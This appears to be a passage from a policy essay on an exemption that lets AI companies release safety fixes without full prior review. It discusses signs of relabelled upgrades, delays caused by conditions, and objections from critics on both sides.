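The most obvious warning that a company is relabelling upgrades as fixes is a rise in the share of updates it calls fixes. The Future Society's changelog figure of 4.8% is too incomplete to serve as a baseline, so a regulator should collect its own figures in the first year. A rise could also have an innocent cause, such as more attacks or faster engineering. Comparing fixes with logged flaws helps to tell these apart. If fixes grow from 5 to 20 in every 100 updates while the number of logged flaws quadruples, the company may just be fixing more flaws. If the number of flaws stays the same, the regulator should look for relabelled upgrades.

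Benchmark scores can be another warning sign. If one fix slightly raises a model's programming score, that may be chance, but ten in a row suggest that the company is including other training. If companies often use the emergency paragraph for flaws that later turn out to be minor, that would suggest they are avoiding tests.

The route can also fail by being too slow. The regulator should publish how long fixes wait for release after the company finishes testing them. If companies keep withdrawing features instead of releasing a fix they have ready, or hold back small fixes to submit them together, the conditions are probably too burdensome. A low number of notices doesn't prove the route works, because a company that finds the paperwork tiresome may leave minor flaws unfixed.

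### The objections from both sides

Some critics think companies will game any exemption, and Volkswagen's case and the weakened commitments that Zhu found are good evidence for that view. AI leaves more room for argument than car exhaust does, because a single training run can improve both safety and capability. The sample clause doesn't remove that ambiguity. A company could split an upgrade into several apparent fixes, each within the margins, and some would get through before the regulator compared them with the last reviewed version.

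Requiring approval for every fix would close that gap but leave known flaws open while the fixes await approval. For most classifier repairs the delay isn't worth it, because the company can quickly reverse a bad repair and the regulator can punish a false label afterwards. The critics have a stronger case on new weights and loosened safeguards, where a mistake may be hard to notice or impossible to undo. The clause requires review before a company loosens safeguards and allows time for review of new weights.

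Critics on the other side think that any condition will cause delay. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, which supports notice for material changes, warns that full procedure for every minor adjustment would freeze the use of AI. Castro would drop approval altogether. Lawyers need time to interpret even a short clause, and a company that is unsure of the rules may wait even when the law lets it ship. Small companies would be delayed most, since they may have nobody assigned to keep the log.

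Some conditions delay a fix more than others. A careful company already tests a fix, releases it gradually and keeps the old version, so requiring those steps should add little delay. Sending a notice after release adds none. The ten working days for new weights do delay a fix, and so do the required tests if the regulator adds new ones each year and never removes old ones. A legislature could cap the time these tests take, for instance at one day for a classifier.

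Having no written conditions wouldn't guarantee speed either. Castro worries that the government could impose constraints through its contracts with AI companies rather than formal rules, and ARI describes the administration as regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days even though there was no review law. A clause that listed the tests a repaired model had to pass, and gave the company the right to ship once the model passed them, could have helped in that situation.
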